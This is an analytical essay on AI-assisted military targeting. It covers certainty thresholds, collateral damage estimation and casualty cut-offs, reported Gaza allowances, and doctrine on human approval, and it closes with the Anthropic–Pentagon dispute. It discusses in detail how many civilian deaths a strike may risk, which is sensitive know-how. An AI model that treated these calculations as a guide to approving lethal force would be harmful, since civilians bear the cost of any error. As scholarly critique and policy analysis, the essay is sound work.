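On average, an attack is worth *pM* − (1 − *p*)*W* − *C*. That is above zero only if:

*p* > (*W* + *C*) / (*M* + *W*)

Suppose that striking a wrong target is nine times as bad as striking a real one is good, for example with *M* = 10 and *W* = 90. With no bystanders, the commander should attack only if *p* is above 90/100, or 0.90. If *C* is 5, the threshold rises to 0.95. If *C* is 10, *p* would have to be above 1, so no amount of certainty is enough, because even a strike on a confirmed target would do as much harm to bystanders as good.

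The formula simplifies the law, under which a commander must first decide whether the target is lawful and only then whether the expected harm to bystanders is excessive. Estimating *C* is also difficult. *p* has to be a real probability, so a model's confidence score can replace it only if the model is calibrated for the population it is used to search.

A threshold that looks strict for one strike permits many mistakes over a campaign. If a force carries out 1,000 strikes, each with *p* = 0.95, it should expect to hit about 50 wrong targets. With *M* = 10, *W* = 90 and no bystanders, the formula gives a positive total for the campaign (950 × 10 − 50 × 90 = 5,000), and every approval could be defensible despite those errors. If software lets the same staff carry out 1,000 strikes instead of 100, the expected number of wrong targets rises from five to 50 even if the standard stays the same.

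The threshold should also rise as a force works down its list, because the most valuable targets normally come first and *M* falls. At *M* = 5 it is about 0.95, and at *M* = 2 it is about 0.98. Staff who run short of good targets should therefore demand stronger evidence for the next one. B., an officer quoted by +972 Magazine, described the opposite practice, with a lower cut-off on days without enough targets.

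### The option of waiting

The formula compares attacking with holding fire, but a commander can often keep watching instead. Suppose *p* is 0.95, with *M* = 10, *W* = 90 and no bystanders. Attacking now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5.0. Suppose also that a few more hours of observation would expose 80% of wrong targets and never lead staff to reject a real one, but a real target would have a 20% chance of escaping in that time.

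- Gain from waiting: the chance of a wrong strike falls from 5% to 1%, which is worth 0.04 × 90 = 3.6.
- Loss from waiting: a real target may escape, which costs 0.95 × 0.20 × 10 = 1.9.
- Value of waiting, then attacking if nothing has ruled the target out: 5.0 + 3.6 − 1.9 = 6.7.

Waiting is better even though *p* was already above the threshold of 0.90, and it stays better until the chance of escape reaches about 38%. Wolf would have a commander compare the same gain and loss when deciding whether a check is feasible. On these numbers, an attacker who struck immediately would have met the standard of certainty but failed in the duty to verify.

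If the probability *p* that the target is real is only 0.85, attacking immediately is worth −5.0, but waiting for an extra check is worth +4.1, because a target that passes the check is about 97% likely to be real. A display that offers only "accept" and "reject" would lead the commander to reject a target worth watching.

### Should a more valuable target lower the bar?

In the formula, the required certainty falls as *M* rises. Schmitt and Schauss defend this as the best account of the law. They multiply the value of the effect an attacker wants by the probability of achieving it, then compare the result with the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability. The probability of success depends on whether the target is correctly identified, whether the weapon would kill or destroy it, and how far the death or damage would bring about the wanted effect.

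When the target is a person, the weapon is equally deadly whether or not the identification is right, so its deadliness cancels out and the threshold above applies with *C* = 0. If killing a commander would achieve only half the intended disruption because a deputy is ready to take over, *M* drops from 10 to 5 and the required certainty rises from 0.90 to about 0.95.

Buildings are different, as Schmitt and Schauss point out, because a weapon chosen for a hardened bunker will do more damage if the "bunker" is really a house. If the chance of destruction were 60% for the bunker and 100% for the house, the threshold would rise from 0.90 to about 0.94.

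They warn against applying their formula mechanically. Their main argument for the formula is that the rule of proportionality already allows more civilian harm when the military advantage is greater, so the law should treat the risk of misidentification the same way.

The analogy with proportionality is open to challenge because proportionality deals with bystanders who die in an attack on somebody else, while a misidentified civilian is the person the attacker is trying to kill. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that balancing ignores the moral differences between intentional and unintentional killing and between killing people and letting them die. Schmitt and Schauss could reply that an attacker who makes an honest mistake doesn't intend to kill a civilian. This reply is convincing when the attacker is 90% sure, but not when the attacker thinks the person is probably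 a civilian and fires anyway.

Balancing can lead to that result. With *W* = 90 and no bystanders, the thresholds look like this:

| Value of a real target (*M*) | Balancing alone | Balancing with a floor of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 810 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the last row, balancing alone would allow an attack on someone who is almost certainly not the target, provided the target is important enough. Haque considers such results reason enough to reject the approach. Schmitt and Schauss accept a minimum level of certainty, since they agree that speculation is never enough, but they would still allow a very valuable attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification". They and Haque therefore disagree about how high the minimum should be.

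Haque sets the minimum level of certainty for an attack at reasonable belief. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his position, the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. Whether a soldier needs more certainty than that depends on the stakes. If three armed men threaten nobody at the moment, a soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, reasonable confidence is enough, and if they seem about to attack many more, reasonable belief is enough. Soldiers must take whatever risks are necessary to become sure enough, or hold their fire.

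Haque argues that, with rare exceptions, targeted killings of people who pose no immediate threat require conclusive reason to believe that they are combatants. A man whom software has flagged and tracked to his home would normally count as posing no immediate threat.

Other scholars want a minimum but set it differently. Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, replaces belief with a preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers usually read as more likely than not. She also rejects the argument that the standard should be higher because killing is worse than letting die, which she calls double-counting. In the illustration, *W* might already be nine times *M* for that reason, so demanding extra certainty would count it twice.

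Corn's proposal, which Schmitt and Schauss also describe, borrows its levels of certainty from US law on police searches. Reasonable suspicion would be enough for enemy soldiers and equipment, probable cause for objects that civilians normally use, and a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who appear to be taking part in hostilities. Unconventional targets far from active fighting would need something like clear and convincing proof. The required level depends on the kind of target and the setting, so staff couldn't lower it by declaring one individual especially important.

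A fixed minimum probability can forbid a shot that would be expected to save lives. For example, guards might see a truck speeding towards a crowded market, with a 40% chance that it carries a bomb that would kill 100 people. They can stop it only by shooting the driver, who is more likely innocent than not. Holding fire means 40 expected deaths, yet a 50% minimum forbids the shot. A defender of the minimum has to accept this or allow an exception for emergencies. But few candidates on a machine-generated list pose such an urgent threat. Many are people at home or buildings that will still be there tomorrow, so staff can usually look again.

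Machine-generated lists also strengthen the case for a minimum, because *M* is easy to exaggerate. The people who estimate a target's value often belong to the organisation that wants to strike it. If they overstate *M* threefold, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.75. Investigators can sometimes establish after a strike who was killed, but they would find it much harder to show that the person's death was worth 10 rather than 30.

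Some critics reject the calculation altogether because they deny that civilian lives and military advantage can be measured on the same scale. Delegates at the drafting conference likewise feared that, under proportionality, attackers could always claim enough advantage to outweigh civilian protection. Schmitt and Schauss concede that nobody can express the value of an attack mathematically, but think competent commanders have a sense of how much a target matters.

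A commander who attacks when 90% sure but refuses at 85%, with no bystanders, is acting as if a wrong strike were between about six and nine times as bad as a right one is good, even if the commander would never state such a ratio. That doesn't show that the ratio is justified, or that the same commander would apply it tomorrow. Writing it down would at least let others challenge it.

### The moral choice in a model's cut-off

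Much of this weighing happens before the commander sees a possible target. Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". When a mistake would harm someone, the evidence alone can't determine how much proof is enough, because that also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Whoever sets the software's cut-off for flagging targets makes this judgment by deciding how many civilians it may wrongly flag to find one more real target.

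Wolf gives an example in which 99% of people who match every feature in a profile are real targets, but requiring a full match misses half of all real targets. Accepting a 90% match would catch more of them but would also flag more civilians. Statistics can describe who is flagged under each threshold but cannot determine which threshold is better.

Lowering the cut-off can add many more non-members than members to the list. In the invented population of 100,000 adults, going from the high cut-off to the middle one added nearly ten non-members for each additional member, and going from the middle to the low one added about 65. An engineer who chose the low setting to "improve coverage" would have accepted that last rate, perhaps without knowing it.

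Checks made after a person is flagged can remove civilians from the list before an attack, but they have to be very good. Among the people added at the low setting, the odds of membership are about 1 to 65, and a threshold of 0.90 requires odds of 9 to 1. A check that confirms 90% of members and 10% of others multiplies the odds by nine, so reaching the threshold would take three such checks, all independent of the model and of each other, which is far more evidence than an operator could get from listening for a man's voice for twenty seconds.

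Even if developers only report the score and leave the decision to the commander, somebody still has to choose which of many thousands of scores to show. Developers also make similar choices during training, when they decide whose records to label as militants' and how heavily to penalise each type of error. Reporting the score therefore wouldn't make developers neutral, though it would help, particularly if the display also gave the error rate at each score level.

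It therefore matters who sets the cut-off. Kobi Leins and Helen Durham ask in Articles of War whether commanders can be expected to know how to question data supplied by private companies, and who is responsible when that data is wrong. If a contractor's default setting determines which candidates appear, someone outside the chain of command has made part of the commander's judgment. The commander could reclaim that part by approving the cut-off in writing, along with the measured error rates and the reason for accepting them.

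### From a group to an individual

Even a well-calibrated score based on phone use and contacts describes everyone with a similar pattern, and may provide no other information about the man in question.

In a hypothetical compound of 100 men, 95 are fighters and five are civilian cooks. The staff know this but cannot tell the men apart. For any one of them, *p* is 0.95, which passes the threshold of 0.90 and Ferzan's more-likely-than-not test. Yet an officer who orders a strike on one man has no evidence that would have been different if that man were a cook. Video of the man loading a rocket launcher would be such evidence, because a cook would probably not be doing that.

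The two cases may differ under Haque's standard, which requires evidence that justifies a belief about the individual. Many philosophers think bare statistics can't justify such a belief. For example, someone who holds one ticket in a 100-ticket lottery has a 99% chance of losing, but doesn't know before the draw that the ticket will lose.

One can argue against this that all evidence is statistical. Witnesses and cameras are both sometimes wrong. The law also treats soldiers as lawful targets because they belong to an army, whatever they are doing. A uniform is only a proxy for membership, so if it is enough, it may seem arbitrary to reject phone records that predict membership equally well.

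But a fighter puts on a uniform because he is a fighter, and a civilian can stay safe by not wearing one. People cannot so easily avoid the signs a profile relies on, such as having a relative in Hamas or changing address when an army orders them to leave. If a profile wrongly marks displaced people as militants, the same error will also affect thousands of them, whereas errors by separate witnesses are more likely to be scattered.

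A group-based score is a good reason to investigate someone but, on its own, a poor reason to kill him. The ICRC writes in its study of customary law, quoted by Schmitt and Schauss, "One cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious." Before approving a strike on a person, a commander could ask the analyst which piece of evidence would probably look different if that person were a civilian. If the analyst can point only to the score, the staff have more checking to do.

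## Estimating civilian harm and judging whether it is excessive

Even if a commander is sure enough about the target, the attack may kill people nearby. To judge whether that harm would be excessive, the commander starts with the staff's collateral damage estimate. The most detailed public account of how staff make these estimates is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A July 2024 version replaced it, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still has the same five levels of analysis. Schools run by NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the Joint Targeting School's course material.

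### How staff make the estimate

Analysts start with the weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance within which the risk to civilians is higher than the method accepts. The radius allows for errors in aim and in the target's recorded location. Analysts draw it around the target and look for civilian buildings and gathering places inside. If they find none, they rate the estimate "low" and stop. Otherwise, they rate it "high" and go to the next level, which assumes a more specific weapon or tighter restrictions on its use.

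Level 1 uses a single radius wide enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory, and levels 2 and 3 narrow the choice of weapon. At these levels, the accepted risk is a less than 10% chance that an unprotected person standing in the open will be seriously wounded. At level 4, analysts also consider how nearby buildings are built, because collapsing structures and debris cause most injuries indoors. Bombs at this level normally have to explode underground or inside the target so that earth or walls absorb the fragments.

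Only level 5 produces a number of casualties, which includes the injured as well as the dead. For each civilian building or outdoor area still within reach of the weapon, the analyst calculates:

casualties = floor area × share of it affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table, which gives different values for day and night and for different building uses. Analysts can replace the table's value if they have observed who is there. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending on the weapon, its fuze and how close the building is.

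Suppose half of a 4,000-square-foot apartment house lies within the radius, and the table gives six people per 1,000 square feet at night (an invented figure). The affected half then holds 12 people. If the building is only in the outer half of the radius, the factor is 0.25 and the estimate is 3. If any part of it is in the inner half, the factor is 1 and the estimate is 12. Moving the aim point a few metres could therefore quadruple the estimate.

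The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that staff never present an estimate of civilian harm as a precise casualty count. Much of the estimation work is now automated, and the Joint Targeting School gives students a one-hour introduction to the software, which comes after the exams and isn't tested.

### What the estimate leaves out

The method excludes pedestrians and passing cars whose presence staff cannot predict, weapon malfunctions, and secondary explosions, such as a bomb setting off stored ammunition. In March 2017, a US bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. According to Defense Daily, the general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused the strike if he had known.

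Estimates of civilian harm usually include people inside the target only if staff know that it also serves civilians or that the enemy is holding human shields there. If the target folder wrongly lists a clinic as a command post, the estimate omits the clinic's patients. This gap is serious because most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

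The calculation also covers only immediate effects. Specialists model chemical clouds and floods separately, but the casualty worksheet has no line for a patient who dies a week later because the hospital lost power, or for children who fall ill from dirty water. As a result, if a strike can't avoid damaging a power line and there is no other civilian concern nearby, analysts record the estimate as "low", even though power lines are on the list of protected objects.

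Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer, argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) that assessments of civilian harm should cover indirect and long-term harm, including displacement and lost livelihoods. This harm is difficult to forecast because the number of later deaths depends on repairs, aid and how the fighting goes. Even if staff cannot estimate that number, they could tell the commander which hospitals and water pumps depend on a power line.

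### The casualty cut-off value

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the expected number of civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. The US definition counts injuries as well as deaths, although people often describe the value as a number of deaths.

The cut-off determines who decides on a strike. That person still has to judge proportionality by comparing the expected civilian harm with the military advantage, because the cut-off does not reflect what a particular strike would achieve. If the cut-off is 10 civilian deaths, a strike expected to kill two civilians along with an easily replaced lookout falls below it, but the harm may well be excessive. A strike above the cut-off may be lawful, for example if it is expected to kill 15 civilians but would destroy a missile about to hit a city.

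The civilian casualty cut-off was introduced partly to help commanders answer lawyers' objections, which helps explain why people confuse it with the legal test. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, told Defense Daily that on 7 October 2001 a military lawyer stopped a drone strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because the four people around him might have been civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. The limit was 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later it was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, though Gersten says it was 30 for Osama bin Laden.

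Referring a strike to a superior doesn't guarantee a second review either. Gersten recalled that whenever he woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilians, Austin told him to do what he thought best. Gersten may have asked only when the case for a strike was strong, but a superior's approval adds little protection if it is always given.

The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it stopped using cut-offs in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch thought cut-offs or something like them were needed to force a conversation about acceptable harm. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired general, objected that a cut-off of zero slows a campaign and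 gives an enemy such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Woods and Deptula could both be right, since a low cut-off may spare people near the strikes while leaving others under the enemy's control for longer.

### The allowances reported in Gaza

+972 Magazine's investigation of Lavender reported that in the first weeks of the war the Israeli army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. One of its sources said the allowance of 20 applied "even without special permission" and that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist" (quoted in Dorsey 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). A New York Times investigation from December 2024 described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike.

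The Israeli military told the Times that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack but that its forces had followed the law. Replying to the Guardian about Lavender, it said that its procedures require assessing military advantage and collateral damage individually for each target, and that it doesn't carry out strikes when the expected harm is excessive.

The two newsrooms reported the same figure of 20, which makes it hard to dismiss, though both relied heavily on unnamed officers. How officers used the allowance is less clear. The procedure could be lawful if they treated 20 as a ceiling and still weighed each strike, although 20 civilian deaths would be very hard to justify for a junior militant. If they took any estimate up to 20 as permission to strike, nobody made the judgment the law requires. Records of officers refusing strikes with estimates below 20 would help show which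 they did.

An allowance for civilian deaths in each strike, like a certainty threshold, does not limit the total number of deaths. One hundred strikes with an allowance of 20 each could kill up to 2,000 civilians without any senior officer having decided that 2,000 was acceptable.

### Two strikes that both show "3"

In hypothetical strike A, three civilians live above the target and are certain to die. In hypothetical strike B, 30 people shelter in a neighbouring basement one night in ten, and nobody knows whether they are there tonight. If they are, the strike will kill all of them. The average is three deaths in both cases (1 × 3 and 0.10 × 30), so a screen that shows only the average displays "3" for both.

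| | Strike A | Strike B |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths | 3 | 3 |
| Most likely number of deaths | 3 | 0 |
| Chance that no civilian dies | 0% | 90% |
| Worst case | 3 | 30 |
| What might reduce the harm | A smaller weapon, or an hour when the residents are out | Finding out whether anyone is in the basement |

The last row is the most useful to a commander who still has time before the strike. If watching the basement entrance for an evening would reveal the people there 80% of the time, and the commander would then call off the strike, the chance of killing them would fall from 10% to 2% and average deaths from 3 to 0.6. Watching the residents in strike A would only confirm that they are at home. The duty to take precautions therefore requires different actions in the two strikes, but a commander who sees only an average of 3 deaths cannot know this.

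With a cut-off of 10, both strikes would pass if staff used the average, but strike B would go to a higher authority if they used the worst case. This choice is implicit in the US worksheet, which has no entry for a 10% chance. An analyst would have to treat the basement as either empty, which gives an estimate of 0, or full, which gives 30 with a casualty factor of 1.

Additional Protocol I doesn't settle the matter either. It prohibits attacks that "may be expected to cause" excessive harm, but doesn't say how likely the harm must be. If "expected" means more likely than not, the expected harm from strike B is zero deaths. If it means the statistical average, the figure is 3, and if it means anything foreseeable, 30. Ten strikes like A or ten like B kill 30 people on average, so a commander who considers only the total over many strikes could treat the two as equal. But with ten strikes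 like B, there is a 65% chance that at least one kills everyone in a full basement.

The commander needs to know the range of possible outcomes and their probabilities, why the estimate is uncertain, what would resolve the uncertainty, and how old the information is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require analysts to warn the commander of the added risk if they have no imagery less than 90 days old. But in a war that displaces people, even imagery recent enough to need no warning may show a building before its present occupants arrived.

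### Whether counting wears away judgment

Dorsey argues more broadly that numbers gradually replace humane judgment. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* begins with Vietnam, where US forces scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. Officials manipulated the data, and the scores did not reflect what was happening in the villages. Concentrating on what can be measured and treating the rest as unimportant is a mistake that critics named after Robert McNamara, then secretary of defence. Dorsey traces the same habit through networks that linked sensors to weapons, drone strikes based on patterns of behaviour, and casualty cut-offs. AI extends it by producing more numbers faster. A similar critique from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the culture of managing complexity through data back to large-scale computing in the 1950s.

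Dorsey describes several ways this could affect a commander. A commander who first sees an estimate of "20" may anchor on it and adjust too little when new information arrives. Someone who repeatedly follows recommendations may lose the ability to make the assessment unaided. A cut-off can also make civilian deaths seem normal as long as they stay within the limit. Dorsey adds in a later article that attention then shifts from avoiding harm to justifying it, although the duty to take precautions comes first and proportionality should be the last safeguard.

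The evidence for this is mostly historical and indirect. Vietnam shows that bad numbers can mislead an army, but not that commanders without numbers would have spared more civilians. As evidence of skill loss, Dorsey cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. Anchoring is well established in psychology, but it works in both directions. If an allowance of 20 civilian deaths makes 15 seem acceptable, a limit of zero means an officer has to defend even one. Anchoring is therefore a stronger argument against high numbers than against numbers in general.

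Defenders of explicit estimates reply that others can check them. If the estimate was 3 deaths and 30 people died, reviewers can see that something went wrong. They have nothing to compare with the result if the commander had only an unspoken sense that the strike was acceptable. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon needs such comparisons because predicted and actual harm differ. A separate Defense Daily report points out that these comparisons could also help the military, since a model that overstates harm restricts commanders unnecessarily.

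The strength of this reply depends on how well the estimates are checked. Marc Garlasco, who helped choose targets for the 2003 Iraq war and later investigated strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon never compares expected deaths with actual ones. He said the planners in 2003 relied on old census figures. A Pentagon spokesman answered that it was generally not practical to isolate how much one tool reduces casualties, because so many other factors affect them. But investigators don't need to isolate a tool's effect to find out whether estimates are accurate. They need only compare the estimate for each strike with the result. Dorsey wants the same comparison, so critics and defenders of numbers agree on this point.

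The second defence is that estimates reveal less harmful options. Staff can recalculate with a smaller warhead, a delayed fuze, a shifted aim point or a different direction of attack, and see which changes lower the estimate. In the apartment example, shifting the aim point could reduce it from 12 to 3. In northern Iraq, Deptula had aircraft drop non-explosive 500-pound concrete bombs on missile systems parked next to mosques.

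Staff may lower the estimate of civilian harm without reducing the harm itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend that artillery shells burst in the air in some cases, because this does less damage to buildings and the estimation method assumes that civilians have taken cover indoors. They acknowledge that an air burst is more dangerous to people in the open. Since the method leaves out passers-by whose presence can't be predicted, the estimate could fall while the danger to people on the street rises.

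### Software that advises on proportionality

The number of people in a building is a fact that investigators may later discover, but there is no such right answer to whether their deaths would be excessive. Software that recommended whether to judge a strike proportionate would therefore have to learn from past human decisions or apply weights that people had chosen.

Both methods could displace the commander's reasoning. A model trained on past approvals can find that a new strike resembles earlier ones, but the resemblance does not explain why this advantage justifies this many deaths. If the earlier approvals were too permissive, the model would reproduce the mistake on a larger scale. Dorsey cites a warning from the ICRC, which expects permissive rules in training data to lead to more civilian death and destruction. The commander might also stop looking for facts that the training data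 did not cover, such as a ceasefire due to begin in an hour.

Software might apply a standard more consistently than human commanders, who also rely on precedent, disagree with each other and become less careful when tired. But consistency is useful only if the standard is right, and a commander can give reasons for a decision that others can challenge. It would be better to use software to flag a strike that seems out of line with earlier ones and require a written explanation. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' doctrine centre, similarly describes damage estimation as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework".

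### A formula for combining ethical scores

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, offer a formal way to choose the weights. They want computers to explore far more simulated scenarios than humans could judge one by one. A human would approve the ethical measures, the software would combine them automatically, and a human would then choose among a few options.

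Their example has two inputs: a force protection score, which represents military advantage, and a proportionality score, where higher means that an attack is more acceptable. They assume that a satisfactory way to measure both already exists, so the proposal doesn't address the hardest part of the problem. They simulate an autonomous weapon that faces many situations in each of two scenarios. Scenario 1 averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and scenario 2 averages 8 and 10.

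The weights depend on how much each score varies within the scenarios. The first method calculates entropy, a measure of how evenly that variation is spread between the two scenarios. The second compares the variation with what a human expert predicted and gives more weight to the attribute that differs more from the prediction. The third compares the entropy of each attribute with that of the others. The software multiplies the average scores by the weights, adds them up and ranks the scenarios:

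| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Difference from the expert's prediction | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |
| Entropy relative to the other attribute | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |

The ranking thus depends on the method. Akay and colleagues take this as a sign that human judgment should be part of the calculation. But the second method uses that judgment strangely, giving proportionality 93% of the weight because the expert's prediction of its variation was slightly off. If the prediction had been exactly right, proportionality would have had zero weight, however much the expert cared about civilians.

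The first method also seems to work against its stated purpose. Akay and colleagues want an attribute to count for less if it varies to a similar degree in every scenario, but entropy is highest in that case, so the formula gives the attribute more weight. Using one minus the entropy (in bits) instead would fit their aim. The weights would then be about 0.38 for force protection and 0.62 for proportionality, and scenario 2 would rank first.

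A deeper difficulty is that how much a factor varies doesn't measure how important it is. Akay and colleagues write that casualties should get less weight if they stay high in every scenario. This makes some sense for ranking options, because a harm that is the same in all of them doesn't help to separate them, but it makes no sense for deciding whether to attack, since the harm might be excessive in every option.

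The only test used 1,200 synthetic samples, 300 for each combination of scenario and attribute, and Akay and colleagues report no trial with commanders. A first trial could show one group of officers only the winning scenario and a second group all three rankings with their weights, then record whether the second group questioned the result more often.

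## What doctrine and policy require of the human decision-maker

Nearly all the published rules on military AI call for human judgment or responsibility. They give much less detail on what a person must do before approving a strike, such as how long to spend reviewing the evidence, which evidence to review, and what to write down. The best-known American rule is about weapons, and it probably doesn't cover most of what the Maven Smart System does.

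### How far Directive 3000.09 reaches

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The department issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, as Liang notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

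The directive permits weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, though people sometimes read it as requiring a human to approve every target. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before fielding. The human judgment may consist of deciding when and where to switch the weapon on. According to Liang, the directive's term "appropriate" has never had a clear definition.

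The directive covers only weapon systems. It comes closest to decision support in its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them. A vision model built into a missile launcher would therefore fall under the directive, while the same model drawing yellow boxes in Maven probably would not. One could argue that Maven becomes part of a weapon system once an operator uses it to order a strike and it passes on the target data, but the text doesn't settle this.

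Software can also move towards the boundary after its approval. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) describe how operators' experiments turned Maven from a video analysis tool into a targeting tool. They call this "intention creep" and argue that a legal review of the first use may not cover the second. They are discussing the reviews of new weapons that Additional Protocol I requires, but the directive has the same weakness if nobody reviews the software again when its use changes.

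Where the directive applies, it requires that operators be trained and that the interface be understandable and show the system's status. But an operator can know that a system is working normally without knowing why it marked a particular truck. The directive sets no minimum review time and doesn't list the evidence an operator must see for each target.

Even this wording may change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). That deadline fell in early September.

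### Principles, a strategy and a declaration

The Pentagon's five AI principles, adopted in 2020, apply more widely than the directive, covering all military AI, in combat or out of it. Personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and care, understand the technology, and be able to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principles are department policy, so they bind staff, but a civilian harmed by a strike can't enforce them.

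Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy mostly concerns speed. Lawfare describes its aim as an "AI-first" force. Liang reports that the department must now require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which leaves the law as the main limit. Lyngaas (2026) writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process a force may use AI. The duties to verify a target and weigh civilian harm still apply, whatever software the staff use.

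Britain's rules are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024 on making AI dependable. It is mandatory within the ministry and covers decision support as well as weapons. Projects must assess ethical risks, and designated senior officers are responsible for AI in their part of the ministry. Most of this work happens before a system reaches its users. The army has tested Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that its backers presented as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). JSP 936 doesn't specify how much of that time the reviewer must have.

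NATO's members agreed on six principles in 2021, including clear human responsibility and AI that people can understand and trace. These are political commitments.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, isn't legally binding either, though more than 50 states have endorsed it. It expressly includes decision support. It also has the most relevant provision on reviewers, which is that states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It doesn't specify what the training should contain or how to check whether it worked.

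| Rule | Does it bind? | Minimum review time | Evidence the reviewer must see | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for US weapon systems | None | System status, but no list of evidence for a target | Auditable technology and data sources |
| Pentagon AI principles | Yes, as department policy | None | None specified for a strike | Auditable methods and design documents |
| January 2026 strategy | Yes, as orders to the department | None | None specified for a strike | None specified for a strike |
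| JSP 936 | Yes, within the British ministry | None | None specified for a strike | Risk assessments and system documents |
| NATO principles | Politically | None | None specified for a strike | General commitment to traceability |
| Political Declaration | No | None | None specified for a strike | Auditable design documents |

The records in the last column mostly concern how developers built a system. An investigator could use them to find out what data trained a model, but not what a commander looked at before approving a particular strike. Ordinary targeting records may show some of what the commander saw. The Pentagon's unpublished 2026 targeting doctrine could also contain stricter requirements.

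Human Rights Watch criticises the international commitments for their abstract language of "responsibility". There is a reason for some of the vagueness, because the time a review needs depends on the target. A building that will still be there next month may warrant far more than twenty minutes, while a launcher about to fire may allow far less. A policy could still require each command to set minimum review times for different kinds of target in advance and to record any exceptions, but none of these six rules does.

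### What Anthropic refused, and what it allowed

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made human approval look like the main safeguard. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Neither objection rules out a system in which Claude sorts the intelligence and a human approves the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the company didn't know whether Claude had been involved in the strike on the school in Minab, but that such a use would not have crossed its red lines.

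Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, reads Anthropic's refusal as a contractor's warning that its technology isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If so, the technology may also be too unreliable to write the summary from which a human chooses a target. Anthropic's distinction between these uses makes sense if humans catch enough of the model's mistakes, but the contract dispute did not establish whether they do.

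The courts haven't settled it either. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a federal court in California found one designation unlawful, partly because it punished the company for speaking publicly. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

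The ruling affects who can set limits on decision support. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. Other suppliers presumably know they face the same risk, so restrictions are more likely to come from Congress or the armed forces than from a software contract.

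### The argument over human approval

Hegseth gave the Pentagon's position to the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, also says that humans remain responsible for the use of force. Consistent with this position, Palantir publicly presents Maven as software that passes possible targets to military leaders to consider.

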